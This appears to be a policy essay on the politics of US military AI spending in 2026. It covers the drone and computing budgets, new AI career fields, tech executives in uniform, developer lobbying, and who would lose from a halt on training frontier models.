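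Senate appropriators proposed much more money for the drones. Their bill, released in November, moved nearly $69 billion from the reconciliation request into yearly funding. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists an additional $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group, to build more of the drone effort into the base budget. If this is added to the $1.0 billion requested, the group's programs would get about $4 billion, or 7 percent of the full request.

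The senators also spread their drone money across the military services, which could help drones but hurt the group. The Army, Navy and Air Force would each have drone money to defend in the next budget, and none would need the group's staff to defend it.

Computing fared much worse. Senate appropriators moved $69 billion to yearly funding, but multiyear munitions contracts, Golden Dome and the F-35 fighter seem to account for about $56 billion of it. The remaining $13 billion or so could not cover the AI Arsenal's $29.5 billion. MeriTalk lists Golden Dome, autonomous systems and munitions among the priorities moved, but not government-owned AI computing.

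The senators could hardly have moved every program into their bill, which totals $1,072.7 billion, about $25 million less than the administration had requested for the same activities. Any program they brought in had to displace something else. Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators’ $1.07 Trillion Defense Bill Shifts $69 Billion From Reconciliation Request* reports that they cut the shipbuilding and research accounts to make room. A new program brought in this way has to compete for money with shipyards, which have employed voters in the same towns for generations.

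### Where the bills stand

In early December 2026, Congress had finished neither the spending bill nor the authorization act. A continuing resolution funded the government until December 11. According to the law firm Akin's briefing *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), the House had passed three of the twelve annual spending bills and the Senate had passed none. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) is still marked as a draft for the committee's vote.

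Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3 and will take over in January. Several people who wrote the Senate bill will be gone by then. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) notes that Mitch McConnell, who chairs the defense spending subcommittee, is retiring and that Susan Collins, who chairs the full committee, lost her race. A program office that spent the year winning their support will have to start again with their successors.

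Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, expects Congress to settle the authorization and spending bills at the same time, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. In late November, Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) reported that the two parties' spending totals were hundreds of billions of dollars apart. Some Democrats also wanted to use the next stopgap spending bill to end the war in Iran.

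Congress hadn't enacted the $350 billion reconciliation request either. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) warns that if the request fails, Congress will have to rewrite much of the yearly defense budget to make room for the programs the administration put in it. Republicans can pass a reconciliation bill with almost no Democratic help while they control both houses, but they will lose that advantage on January 3. Only a few working weeks remain and senior Republican appropriators oppose the idea, so Congress will probably not provide most of the $54.6 billion, or any of the $29.5 billion, in the form the Pentagon wanted.

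The White House has asked Congress to prepare for a continuing resolution through March 31, and its budget office sent a list of programs that would need exceptions from the usual limits on funding and new projects. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) mentions more than $20 billion for submarines, $5 billion for Golden Dome, and exceptions for munitions, a new battleship and the redesign of an aircraft carrier, but no AI program. Akin doesn't give the whole list, so the AI Arsenal or the drone program could be on it. But $29.5 billion for computing would have been one of the largest items, and a lawyer writing for government contractors would have had good reason to mention it.

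### Software that competes with fuel

The military often buys subscriptions to AI software from its operation and maintenance accounts, where they compete for money with running costs such as fuel, repairs, exercises and civilian salaries. Officials generally have to obligate this money within the fiscal year. Separate procurement accounts pay for equipment such as trucks and missiles, and research accounts pay for development.

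A subscription looks more like a running cost than like buying equipment such as a truck, because the supplier updates the product continually and the customer pays each year to keep using it. The Pentagon created a separate appropriation for software a few years ago, but it is still a limited pilot. Lackey (2026) explains in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that military commands still pay for most of their software from operation and maintenance funds.

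Suppose a regional command pays Larkfield, the invented developer, $3 million a year for its fuel-planning tool. A war breaks out, and the command has to fly more and pay more for fuel. To cover the cost, the commander can cancel an exercise, put off truck repairs or let the Larkfield subscription lapse. If he lets it lapse, Congress doesn't vote on the decision, and the member of Congress who represents Larkfield's district may hear about it only from the company.

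Something similar happened to training budgets in 2026. By May the war with Iran had cost at least $29 billion, according to the Pentagon's comptroller. The head of the Navy, Admiral Daryl Caudle, said that his budget had not been prepared with the war in mind and that the Navy was already cutting exercises, flight hours and instruction for recruits. Such cuts gave software sellers reason to worry that their contracts would not be renewed.

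On June 24 the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency money, including $67.1 billion for defense. The defense part included $17.3 billion for operations, $21 billion for munitions and $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no detail on what that last sum would buy. Lackey complained that none of it was specifically for AI software and asked Congress to add a separate line for it. In mid-November Congress still had no clear plan for passing the request.

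Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI-assisted planning software to several combatant commands. He acknowledges that the company has a commercial interest in the money he is asking for, and says he would want Congress to refill the accounts even if competitors won the orders. He may be sincere, but Onebrief would still gain, because its existing work with several commands puts it in a good position to win new orders.

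His article shows how a constituency begins to advocate for its own interests. Onebrief has money at stake, knows which accounts the money comes from, and can make its case in *War on the Rocks*, a magazine for people who work in national security. Lackey adds that investors in defense technology expect returns and that most firms in the sector depend on government contracts, although the sector gets less than 1 percent of the Pentagon's contract dollars. A frontier developer with millions of civilian customers doesn't depend on government contracts in the same way.

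His self-interest doesn't make his description of the budget wrong. Anyone can check which accounts pay for software, and a commander who needs a planning tool shouldn't have to give up repairs to keep it. His self-interest matters more in judging his remedy, a separate budget line, which would help companies like his by giving legislators an amount for AI software to defend each year. Congress could instead add general operating money, which would protect training and software equally and let commanders decide how much software they need.

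A separate budget line would also carry some risk for the sellers. A legislator who wants to cut AI software now has trouble finding it, because dozens of offices buy it in small amounts with money from very large accounts. If it had its own line, a legislator could strike it with one amendment.

Lackey's argument is for buying more AI software, and it would be just as strong if developers never trained a larger model.

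### Orders without much money behind them

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the Pentagon's AI strategy and demanded "any lawful use" terms in Pentagon contracts. The strategy includes a group of Pace Setting Projects, which the Department of War describes as demonstrations of the speed and focus it wants from the whole department. The projects are also supposed to complete what it calls the foundations for AI, meaning infrastructure, data, models, policies and skilled people.

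The Pentagon requested $500 million for these projects to help automate cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance. It called this money "additional", so the projects presumably have other funding. But the $500 million was in the reconciliation request, along with funding for the rest of the new technology. Officials can start such projects by reassigning people and existing money, and a later secretary can stop them the same way.

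On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on rapid AI adoption and cyber defense across the government. Three days later he issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which Lackey describes as directing every part of the national security establishment to speed up its use of AI. The memorandum has four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability.

A presidential memorandum can quickly change what officials do. An agency head who has to show progress on AI adoption will probably appoint someone to produce it, and that person then has a job connected with AI. But a memorandum can't appropriate money, and the next president can withdraw it. The White House's emergency request to Congress, sent nineteen days after NSPM-11, included no money specifically for carrying out the memorandum, at least for AI software. Agencies therefore had to find the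 money in accounts that the war was already depleting.

Of the existing programs, GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform, comes closest to creating an everyday need for frontier models. If it disappeared, people throughout the department would notice within hours. But employees who use it to summarize regulations don't depend on it for their salaries, and they may be nearly as happy with last year's model.

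The number of people with access to such a platform is also a poor measure of how hard they would fight for it, because developers can offer access at very low prices, as they did when they charged civilian agencies a dollar or less for their models. A better measure would be how many offices would pay for GenAI.mil from their own operating budgets if asked.

### A headquarters for autonomous weapons

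Drones may soon have the most powerful owner of the three. On September 30 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters that would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star officer. He wants it to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers that the Army or Navy has over its own forces. Vincent obtained a one-page memorandum of November 30 with the command's timetable (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

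Owen West and Max Strasiser, who wrote it, run Project Agincourt, the team that is setting up the command. They gave the team until December 4 to direct the services on new career fields for robotics, until December 31 to confer with Congress about the command's powers, and until January 7 to nominate its commander. The command is supposed to begin limited operations by October 1, 2027.

Congress has to authorize a new combatant command by law, so Hegseth can't create one by himself. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress doesn't act, he "can delegate available authorities as necessary". He could apparently give some staff and some of his own powers to a temporary headquarters, which would at first look a lot like a combatant command. But a new secretary could dissolve it, and it would have to borrow people and money from organizations that might want them back.

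If Congress approves the command, it would have most of what a weapons program needs to survive: a senior officer who testifies for it, a permanent staff, and a mission assigned to nobody else. The Air Force officers who wanted a new bomber kept wanting it through Carter's cancellation and three years without production money. Officers who spend their careers on drones could be just as persistent.

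But they would be defending drones, and the memorandum defines the command's mission as building and sustaining cheap unmanned systems in large numbers and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. A commander trying to keep each drone cheap may prefer a small model that runs on a cheap chip to a frontier model. He would need a frontier developer's help for some work, such as planning a large operation, but he could ask for thousands more drones without asking for a more capable model.

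### Which commitments are likely to last

Of these programs, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group is the most likely to receive annual funding. No committee proposed less than the $1.0 billion the administration requested in the annual bill, and Senate appropriators wanted to add more. The new Democratic majorities may change the amount, but $1.0 billion would be more than four times what the group had before. The military case for the group is also clear, since drones have changed how armies fight and Iran and other opponents have many of them. Support on this scale should continue even if Congress never provides the $53.6 billion.

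Congress has made a smaller commitment that is more closely related to frontier AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) notes that the act has a subtitle on AI. According to DefenseScoop, the act also requires a steering committee on advanced AI to study what rivals are developing, including any attempt at artificial general intelligence, a still hypothetical AI with human-like ability across most tasks. The deputy defense secretary must report the committee's findings to Congress by January 31, 2027, along with a broad assessment of the resources that AI will require.

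The report could affect Pentagon spending, even though a steering committee costs very little and the reports Congress orders often go unread. It is due just before the administration normally sends Congress its next budget. If it includes an estimate that the Pentagon needs several new data centers, officials can cite it when they ask for the money, and legislators will have trouble dismissing an estimate they ordered themselves.

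Subscriptions are likely to last out of habit, even though no single program supports them. Many offices will renew them most years because the software is useful and fairly cheap compared with a ship or a squadron, but some will drop them when budgets are tight. The spending would have a defender whose job depended on it only if it had a separate budget line or a central office paid for everyone.

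The AI Arsenal was still only a request in December 2026, but if Congress gave the Pentagon even a few billion dollars to start, the program could soon become hard to stop. The government would own buildings that need electricity, guards and technicians every year, and chips that it would have to replace or let become obsolete. Officials could then argue that the taxpayer has already paid for most of a data center and should pay to finish it. The next budget request, in early 2027, should make it clearer whether they are seriously trying to get that far, because it will either include the AI Arsenal in the yearly bill or leave it for another reconciliation bill.

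## Careers, staff movement and lobbying

On October 31, 2025, the Army created 49B, a specialty for officers in artificial intelligence and machine learning. Officers who join it tie their careers to the technology much more closely than a colonel who runs an AI project for two years and then moves on.

### An officer's stake in a specialty

The first 49B officers came from other parts of the Army. Officers with a few years of service could apply in January and early February 2026, and the Army planned to move the successful applicants into the specialty by October 1. It was unclear how many officers the Army wanted, according to DefenseScoop's *Army creates AI career field, pathway for officers to join* (2025). According to the U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* (2025), 49B officers receive graduate-level training and then build, deploy and maintain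 AI systems, for example in logistics and robotics. The Army may later open the field to warrant officers, who are technical specialists.

An officer's chances of promotion depend partly on how many senior posts his specialty has. Suppose an artillery captain transfers to 49B, the Army's AI specialty, and spends two years in graduate school while his old colleagues command gun batteries. Ten years later he hopes to become a lieutenant colonel. If the Army has abolished the AI specialty by then, he has to compete for artillery posts against officers who never left. He therefore has good reason to argue for more AI posts, and generals may well ask him how many the Army needs.

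The Army's space specialty is an example of how such a field can grow. In October 2026 the Army moved 600 enlisted soldiers into its Space Operations Branch, which had never had permanent enlisted members (Sampson, 2026, *US Army transfers 600 enlisted soldiers to Space Operations Branch*). Soldiers who can spend their whole careers on space work have more reason to defend it than those who will soon return to another branch. The AI specialty is only for officers so far and doesn't have its own branch.

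These officers would still have plenty to do under a halt, because their job is to make AI work in the Army's systems, and fitting existing models into an organization that large would take years. An error-prone model may even need more specialists to look after it than a better one.

### Robotics specialists and instructors

Robotics is further along than AI as a military career. The Army already had two specialties for drones and robots when its acting secretary, Adam Telle, issued a memorandum on October 1, 2026. *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the memorandum adds positions for these specialists to every unit that could use them. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the plan covers aviation, armor, artillery, supply and engineer units.

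Many parts of the Army have some stake in robots, but their interests are often divided. An armor officer who receives a company of robotic vehicles still belongs to a branch built around tanks, and he may see the robots as competing with tanks for the same money.

As Vincent reported, the November 30 memorandum on the planned Autonomous Warfare Command includes plans for robotics careers in all the services, but it doesn't create any career fields. Each service still has to write job descriptions, train instructors and decide how many senior posts to offer, and a service whose leaders dislike the idea can delay this work.

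Congress could make the change more permanent, because a later secretary can quickly withdraw a memorandum but would need Congress to abolish a statutory career field. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defense bill for 2027 would create a robotics command with its own budget line and dedicated career fields. As of October, the House had no matching provision.

The Pentagon also needs people to teach its employees to use AI. Soon after it launched GenAI.mil in December 2025, DefenseScoop found that military personnel had mixed opinions of the platform and many questions about how to use it in their daily work. Instructors, some of whom work for contractors, answer those questions. New models create a little more work for them, because each one makes last year's course out of date. But instructors would have new recruits to teach every year even if the models didn't change, and they would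 lose work if a model were so good that nobody needed a course.

### Executives in uniform

In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new Reserve unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, who had led research at OpenAI. An officer normally needs 15 to 20 years to reach that rank. *Destacamento 201, la unidad del Ejército de EE UU dirigida por ejecutivos* (El País, 2026) reports that the four trained for about four weeks and that many in the military saw this as favoritism.

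Three more executives joined the corps in June 2026. The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) lists them as the chief technology officers of the network company Cloudflare and the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures, and a co-founder of Facebook's AI research laboratory. By then, Weil and McGrew had both left OpenAI, according to the same source.

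The new officers signed eight-year contracts and owe the Army at least 112 hours a year, or fourteen working days, according to Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* (2026). A lieutenant colonel's part-time pay means little to tech executives, so serving in the unit hardly makes them dependent on the Army. It does give them a chance to influence what the Army thinks it needs.

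The Army has rules against the obvious conflicts of interest for members of Detachment 201. Members must disclose their finances confidentially and stay out of any matter that affects them, and lawyers review each task. An Army spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the law bars members from selecting suppliers (*Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201*, 2026). Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said that Sankar couldn't work on any AI program in his reserve role but had helped with managing talent.

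These rules cover individual purchases, so they are less useful against advice that increases demand for a whole kind of product. Miller said that the first four officers helped develop a plan to send software developers to operational units. The plan may be excellent and doesn't select a supplier, but a division with its own software developers will probably buy more software, which some of the officers' employers sell. The Army has released too few details to judge how closely the advice related to the companies' business.

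Miller also said the executives could not simply advise the Army as civilians because they wanted to serve and because units respond differently to someone in uniform. If he is right, the uniform adds to their influence, as critics complain.

The Army now also offers direct commissions to younger people with three to five years in technology jobs. They can enter as lieutenants or captains and serve in operational units or on commanders' staffs. The Navy is recruiting former startup employees for a similar reserve unit. These junior officers may eventually have more effect than the seven executives, partly because there could be many more of them. In addition, a reservist who spends one week with a brigade and the next at a software company learns what the brigade wants before the company's competitors do.

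### Between the Pentagon and the companies

Frontier developers have also recruited former officials. OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, to its board in June 2024. In August 2025 Anthropic formed an advisory council on national security whose members included Patrick Shanahan, a former acting defense secretary, and former senators Roy Blunt and Jon Tester. People like these can tell a company which office has a problem its product might solve, and former colleagues will probably return their calls. But their help has limits. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk six months after the company formed its council.

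The older defense companies employ far more former Pentagon officials than a frontier developer with one general on its board and a few former officials on its staff. In 2021 GAO reported that 14 of the largest contractors had employed 1,718 former senior and acquisition officials in 2019, or about 123 per company. The count did not cover frontier developers, which then sold very little to the military.

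GAO counted 1,718 former officials who went from running or buying weapons programs to working for the companies that sell them. An official who negotiates with a contractor may therefore be thinking about his next job. But the count can't show that any of these former officials did a contractor a favor. Someone who has spent twenty years on submarine sonar may join a sonar company because no one else needs that knowledge. The count also misses former officials who join an investment fund that owns part of a contractor, a common way into the newer defense companies.

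People also move from business into the Pentagon. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, was an executive at Uber. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg co-founded Cerberus, an investment firm. Owen West, who leads the work on the Autonomous Warfare Command, was an energy trader at Goldman Sachs. These careers may make them more inclined to trust young companies and private investors, which helps frontier developers and other sellers of new technology, but none gives them a personal reason to want larger models.

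Some officials also have money at stake, though not always much. Army Undersecretary Michael Obadal bought between $1,001 and $15,000 of SpaceX stock when the company went public in June 2026, according to *Army leader is personally investing money in this defense contractor* (Levinthal, 2026). SpaceX owns xAI and does billions of dollars of business with the Pentagon, though none with the Army. An Army spokesperson said Obadal had used an ordinary brokerage account, as any member of the public could. The investment looks bad, but it is too small to be a good reason for an official to risk his career.

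### What the developers lobby for

US law requires organizations that lobby the federal government to report each quarter what they spent and which subjects they discussed. OpenAI and Anthropic still spend little on lobbying compared with large technology companies, but both have increased their spending in every quarter of 2026.

| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | $3.1 million | Just under $3 million |
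| January–March 2026 | $1.6 million | $1.0 million |
| April–June 2026 | $1.97 million | $1.2 million |
| July–September 2026 | $2.11 million | $1.53 million |

Anthropic's 2025 lobbying total comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025* gives OpenAI's, citing the reform group Issue One. The quarterly figures are from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), Quartz (2026) and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). By comparison, Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Meta also lobbies for its social networks, so its total is a poor measure of lobbying on frontier AI.

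Defense is a small part of the lobbying these two developers report. OpenAI spent $890,000 on lobbying in the last quarter of 2025, when it already had its Pentagon contract. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for that quarter lists AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy as topics. Its lobbyists contacted Congress, the White House and the Commerce and Labor departments. The report lists no defense bill and no contact with the Pentagon, but it covers only OpenAI's own lobbyists, and outside firms file separately.

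Anthropic listed Pentagon procurement, supply-chain risk and acceptable use policy as lobbying subjects in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios, and Pentagon procurement again in the second. But the Pentagon excluded the company in the middle of the first quarter, and all three subjects were part of that dispute. Anthropic was probably trying to reverse the exclusion, or at least to change the rules behind it. Its lobbying is therefore weaker evidence of an interest in bigger defense budgets than lobbying on an appropriation bill would be.

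The lobbying subjects in the latest quarter were more general. Infobae reports that Anthropic listed children's online safety, export controls and a bill to make data-center companies pay electricity costs that households now bear. OpenAI discussed security tests for its most advanced models, safety oversight and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (Exame, 2026) notes that a listed subject doesn't show whether the company supported or opposed a bill, and that spending doesn't prove its lobbying succeeded.

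Most of the companies that lobby on AI in defense bills are defense contractors. According to Truthout, Huntington Ingalls, a shipbuilder, tied AI to unmanned boats in its 2025 lobbying, and Honeywell discussed AI funding with the Navy in connection with the 2026 defense appropriations. Applied Intuition, which makes software for autonomous vehicles, raised its lobbying spending on such subjects from $550,000 in 2024 to $910,000 in 2025. These companies want money for boats, vehicles and cybersecurity that contain AI, and most of them would get it just as easily even if nobody trained a larger frontier model.

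People worried about the dangers of AI also lobby on the defense authorization act. One lobbying disclosure from July 2026 covers both the House and Senate versions and concerns the danger of uncontrolled superintelligence. Congress passes the act nearly every year, so it is a convenient place to add any kind of AI provision.

More lobbyists worked on AI in 2025 than on defense or energy, according to a Public Citizen count that Sludge (2026) reported. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* put lobbying firms' income from AI work that year at almost $130 million. In a Financial Times report summarized in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute said the effort was as much about deterring regulation as about winning government support for the industry. If Congress considered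 a halt, it would hear from this much larger lobby, which would exist even without defense contracts.

### Election money

AI companies and investors are also funding election campaigns on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million pledged. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It supports candidates who favor light national rules over separate state laws. Meta has its own political committees with similar aims. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards on AI.

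Neither side's stated purpose has much to do with defense. But the two can't always be separated, because Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in Anduril. A senator who wins with such a firm's help may later vote for drones and against a halt, and both votes would please her donors.

How much the money can achieve is uncertain. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argued in October 2025 that opponents of the spending were too afraid of it. There was only weak evidence that Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group, had swung elections, though many people expected the new committees to repeat its success. Leicht, the AI policy writer, thought the threat serious enough that advocates of AI safety should make a deal with the industry soon. Even if the money changes few election results, it may discourage members of Congress who don't want to risk having it spent against them.

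### Where the jobs are

In the 1970s and 1980s the Air Force had B-1 bomber contractors in 48 states. Members of Congress have much less to defend at home when the contracts are for frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI are both headquartered in San Francisco, most of which lies in a single House district, and their engineers could easily find other work. Their suppliers don't add much for members to defend either, because chips are a developer's largest expense and most advanced chips come from Taiwan.

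The AI industry is building data centers across the country, but they need few people to run them. Virginia has more data centers than any other state. In 2024, its legislature's research commission found that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center employs about 50 people full-time, roughly half of them contract workers. Construction takes a year or more and employs about 1,500 people at its peak. The commission estimated that the data center industry supported 74,000 jobs in Virginia, mostly through continued construction.

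A campus of eight such buildings would employ about 400 people once finished. That would make it a sizable employer in a small town, but an aircraft factory may employ thousands and buys parts from hundreds of other companies.

Taxes may create more support than jobs do. The commission found that the industry provided up to 31 percent of local revenue in the Virginia localities with established data centers. A county that pays its teachers with this money has good reason to protect it. Thorpe's research on defense spending suggests that such a county's representative will care most if the county has few other large taxpayers. But many residents don't want a data center nearby, partly because they fear higher electricity bills, so the representative may also hear from angry voters.

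These data centers would stay open after a halt. They could still run existing models, and their owners would still pay property tax. The people expecting the next data center would lose the most, especially construction workers. An electrician who moves from site to site needs a new project when the old one ends, much as the production lines Kurth described needed follow-on orders. Construction workers also live in every district, and their unions are experienced. They are probably the closest thing frontier AI has to the workforce of a weapons program, but businesses and consumers pay for nearly all of their work.

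### Employees who object

People with a stake in a company sometimes disagree with its managers. Google's employees forced it out of Project Maven, and years later, in February 2026, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their employers to support Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Some later backed Anthropic in court. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. Employees of frontier developers have also asked for slower development, most prominently in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter.

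Many of these people own shares in their companies, and a halt would probably make those shares less valuable. Their protests are good evidence that you can't predict a person's politics from income alone. The protests also make it harder for a developer to tell Congress that everyone who understands the technology wants it to continue.

The protests of 2026 had less effect than the one in 2018. OpenAI kept its Pentagon agreement, with stricter terms on surveillance, and Google signed its own classified agreement in May. A developer can also hire people who don't object to defense work, and staff who do object may resign, as Kalinowski did. The staff who remain are then more likely to want the next contract, even if the defense work changed no one's opinion.

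## Interest in using AI and interest in scaling it

An OpenAI engineer who enjoys defense work will want the next Pentagon contract, but he may not need a larger model to carry it out. Someone who would lose money, work or standing if the military gave up the models it already has has an interest in using AI. Someone who would lose them if developers stopped training more capable models has an interest in scaling it. Officials who speak of American "AI dominance" usually mean both, and nobody has to choose between using AI and scaling it as long as new models keep arriving. If training more capable models were halted, the military could still use the existing ones.

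### Three kinds of halt

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, now trains frontier models. Its sixth model runs in a cloud supplier's data centers, and an integrator has built it into a map that officers use on a classified network. A Pentagon program office pays for the map, and an Army major from the new AI specialty maintains it at a headquarters in Hawaii. Larkfield has just ordered the chips for its seventh model when Congress passes a halt.

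The table shows what each of them would lose under three versions of the law.

| | Training stops, existing models stay | Training stops except for the military | Training also stops in rival countries, with inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Sales of the seventh model and its lead over competitors | Civilian sales of the seventh model | Sales of the seventh model and its lead over competitors |
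| Integrator | Features that need a better model | Little | Features that need a better model |
| Program office | Projects that depend on the seventh model | Money, since new models would cost it far more | Projects that depend on the seventh model |
| Officer | A better tool, perhaps while an enemy gets one | Little | A better tool |
| Cloud supplier | Orders for training computers | Most orders for training computers | Orders for training computers |

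If training stops and existing models stay in use, Larkfield saves the cost of training. But competitors will probably catch up with its sixth model, and then it can't charge much more than they do. Most of the lost revenue would be from businesses and consumers, who are most of its customers. The cloud supplier can rent some of the new chips, though probably not all, to people who run existing models.

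The integrator might even benefit. Hindustan Times' *Alex Karp is saying what every angry CEO is thinking about AI* explains that Palantir's product sits on top of other companies' models. Palantir's chief executive has complained about how much developers learn from their business customers' data and decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic both have policies against training on that data, but Anthropic has launched its own products for law, science and security, where other companies were already selling software built on its models. A developer could still launch such products with an old model, but it couldn't train a new one good enough to make the integrator's software unnecessary.

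The program office and the major would keep their budget and their posts. The office has a problem only if it has promised something the sixth model can't do. Agent Network, a project in Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy, is an example of how this could happen. The Department of War wants it to develop AI agents that help with everything from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. If today's models prove too unreliable for that, the people running Agent Network will need better ones, and a halt would leave them unable to finish the project.

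A military exemption would spare the officers, but it would shift the cost of training to the Pentagon. Today businesses and consumers cover most of that cost, so the Pentagon gets each new model cheaply. Suppose the seventh model costs $6 billion to train and the Pentagon would have paid $60 million a year to use it. If Larkfield may sell it only to the military, the Pentagon has to pay the other $5.94 billion or go without the model.

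If it found the money, Larkfield's military business would start to resemble a fighter manufacturer's, with only one customer. Once the seventh model was finished, Larkfield's researchers and chips would have no other permitted work of this kind, so the company would have a strong reason to propose an eighth. This is Kurth's follow-on imperative, which is weak for a developer with millions of civilian customers. The exemption would win over some officers who would otherwise oppose the halt, much as other work helped the weapons laboratories manage without nuclear tests. But it would also create the kind of dependent contractor that critics of the current deals worry about, and training would continue in secret.

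The companies would lose about as much from a verified halt that bound China as from one that didn't. The major would no longer have to worry that a rival was getting a better model. The Pentagon's loss would depend on how the agreement set the limit. The United States would keep its lead if every country had to stop where it was, but if the agreement set a ceiling on capability, China could train up to it and the lead would disappear.

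Some officials care a great deal about that lead. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2026 that the United States was six to twelve months ahead of China and might be able to extend its lead, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. An official who wants to stay ahead could oppose even a perfectly verified halt without having any program to protect, so opposition to such a halt is weaker evidence of self-interest than it first appears.

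China might be willing to discuss a verified halt. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the Chinese won't engage on nuclear arms control or missile defense but seem more interested in AI, where they see a gap that may favor the United States. A country that is behind has reason to want the leader to stop. A halt could still be a good bargain, but American officials would closely examine where it set the limit.

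### Why users may need the next model

Hegseth wrote in the same strategy that the Pentagon "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He told the CDAO to arrange with suppliers for the military to get the latest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. A developer that stops releasing new models while its competitors continue will do badly by this criterion.

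The link between military use and scaling is less direct here than it appears, because the rule measures how far the military is behind the public. Under a binding halt, developers would release nothing more capable, and every office could meet the 30-day rule with the model it already had. An official whose superiors judge him by this rule has a stake in prompt access, but he loses nothing under the rule if the whole industry stops.

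Hegseth also gave officials reasons to get more people using AI. Future funding for AI projects is to depend mainly on how much they are used and how much they help, and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI risk losing funding. Military Times' *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (2026) quotes Michael as saying that AI users had risen from about 80,000 a month to 1.5 million in six months. By September, GenAI.mil alone had more than 2 million users in a week, according to Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026). These users would be a large constituency for keeping GenAI.mil, but most of them probably don't need a larger model for their paperwork.

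The better argument that using AI leads to scaling it is about work against an opponent. Suppose a cyber unit uses a model to find flaws in the Pentagon's own software before an enemy does. The enemy's model can find 100 flaws, and the unit's model finds 90 of them in time, which leaves 10 open. A year later the enemy has a better model that can find 150. The unit's model still finds the same 90, which leaves 60 open, so it has lost much of its value.

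A model that summarizes travel regulations does not become less useful when China trains a better model. An enemy's better model would often make software defense, deception and finding targets quickly harder, but it would not do the same to payroll, spare parts management or most paperwork.

Officials who do the first kind of work have the clearest interest in scaling. In March, some government leaders privately wanted Anthropic's models back for warfighting and cyber defense, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). They thought the company was a big reason the United States was ahead of China in using AI for defense. Within weeks of the Pentagon's ban, the National Security Agency was deploying Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. Those officials wanted a model that Anthropic had already trained, but they would presumably want its successor for the same reason.

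A model loses its value faster when rivals improve faster. Axios' *Anthropic ban may threaten the military's AI advantage over China* (2026) describes the advantage in AI as a matter of "weeks and days". That seems too short for most military work, since an army needs longer to train people on a new tool. It is more plausible for exploiting software flaws, because an attacker can use a newly discovered one the same day.

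Michael also told the senators that Chinese companies copy American models through "distillation", in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. If he is right that they depend on this, a halt that applied only to American developers would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have no newer American models to copy. It is unclear how much it would slow them, since China also trains its own models and its developers might put more effort into that.

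### Why an older model is often enough

Associated Press' *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reports what special operations leaders said about AI at a conference in Florida in May 2026. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, said people must be confident that AI will "deliver violence only where we intend". His top enlisted official wanted AI to handle administrative tasks, and his head of acquisition wanted it to reduce the mental work of mundane tasks.

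The head of Air Force special operations told Congress that in the Iran war his troops used AI "bots" to turn top-secret intelligence into a secret-level version within seconds, so that they could share it more easily with drone operators. This is valuable in a war, and a mistake could expose a source. But once a model does it well, a more capable model adds little. The unit gains more from a secure connection between the top-secret and secret networks and a good check on what the bot leaves in.

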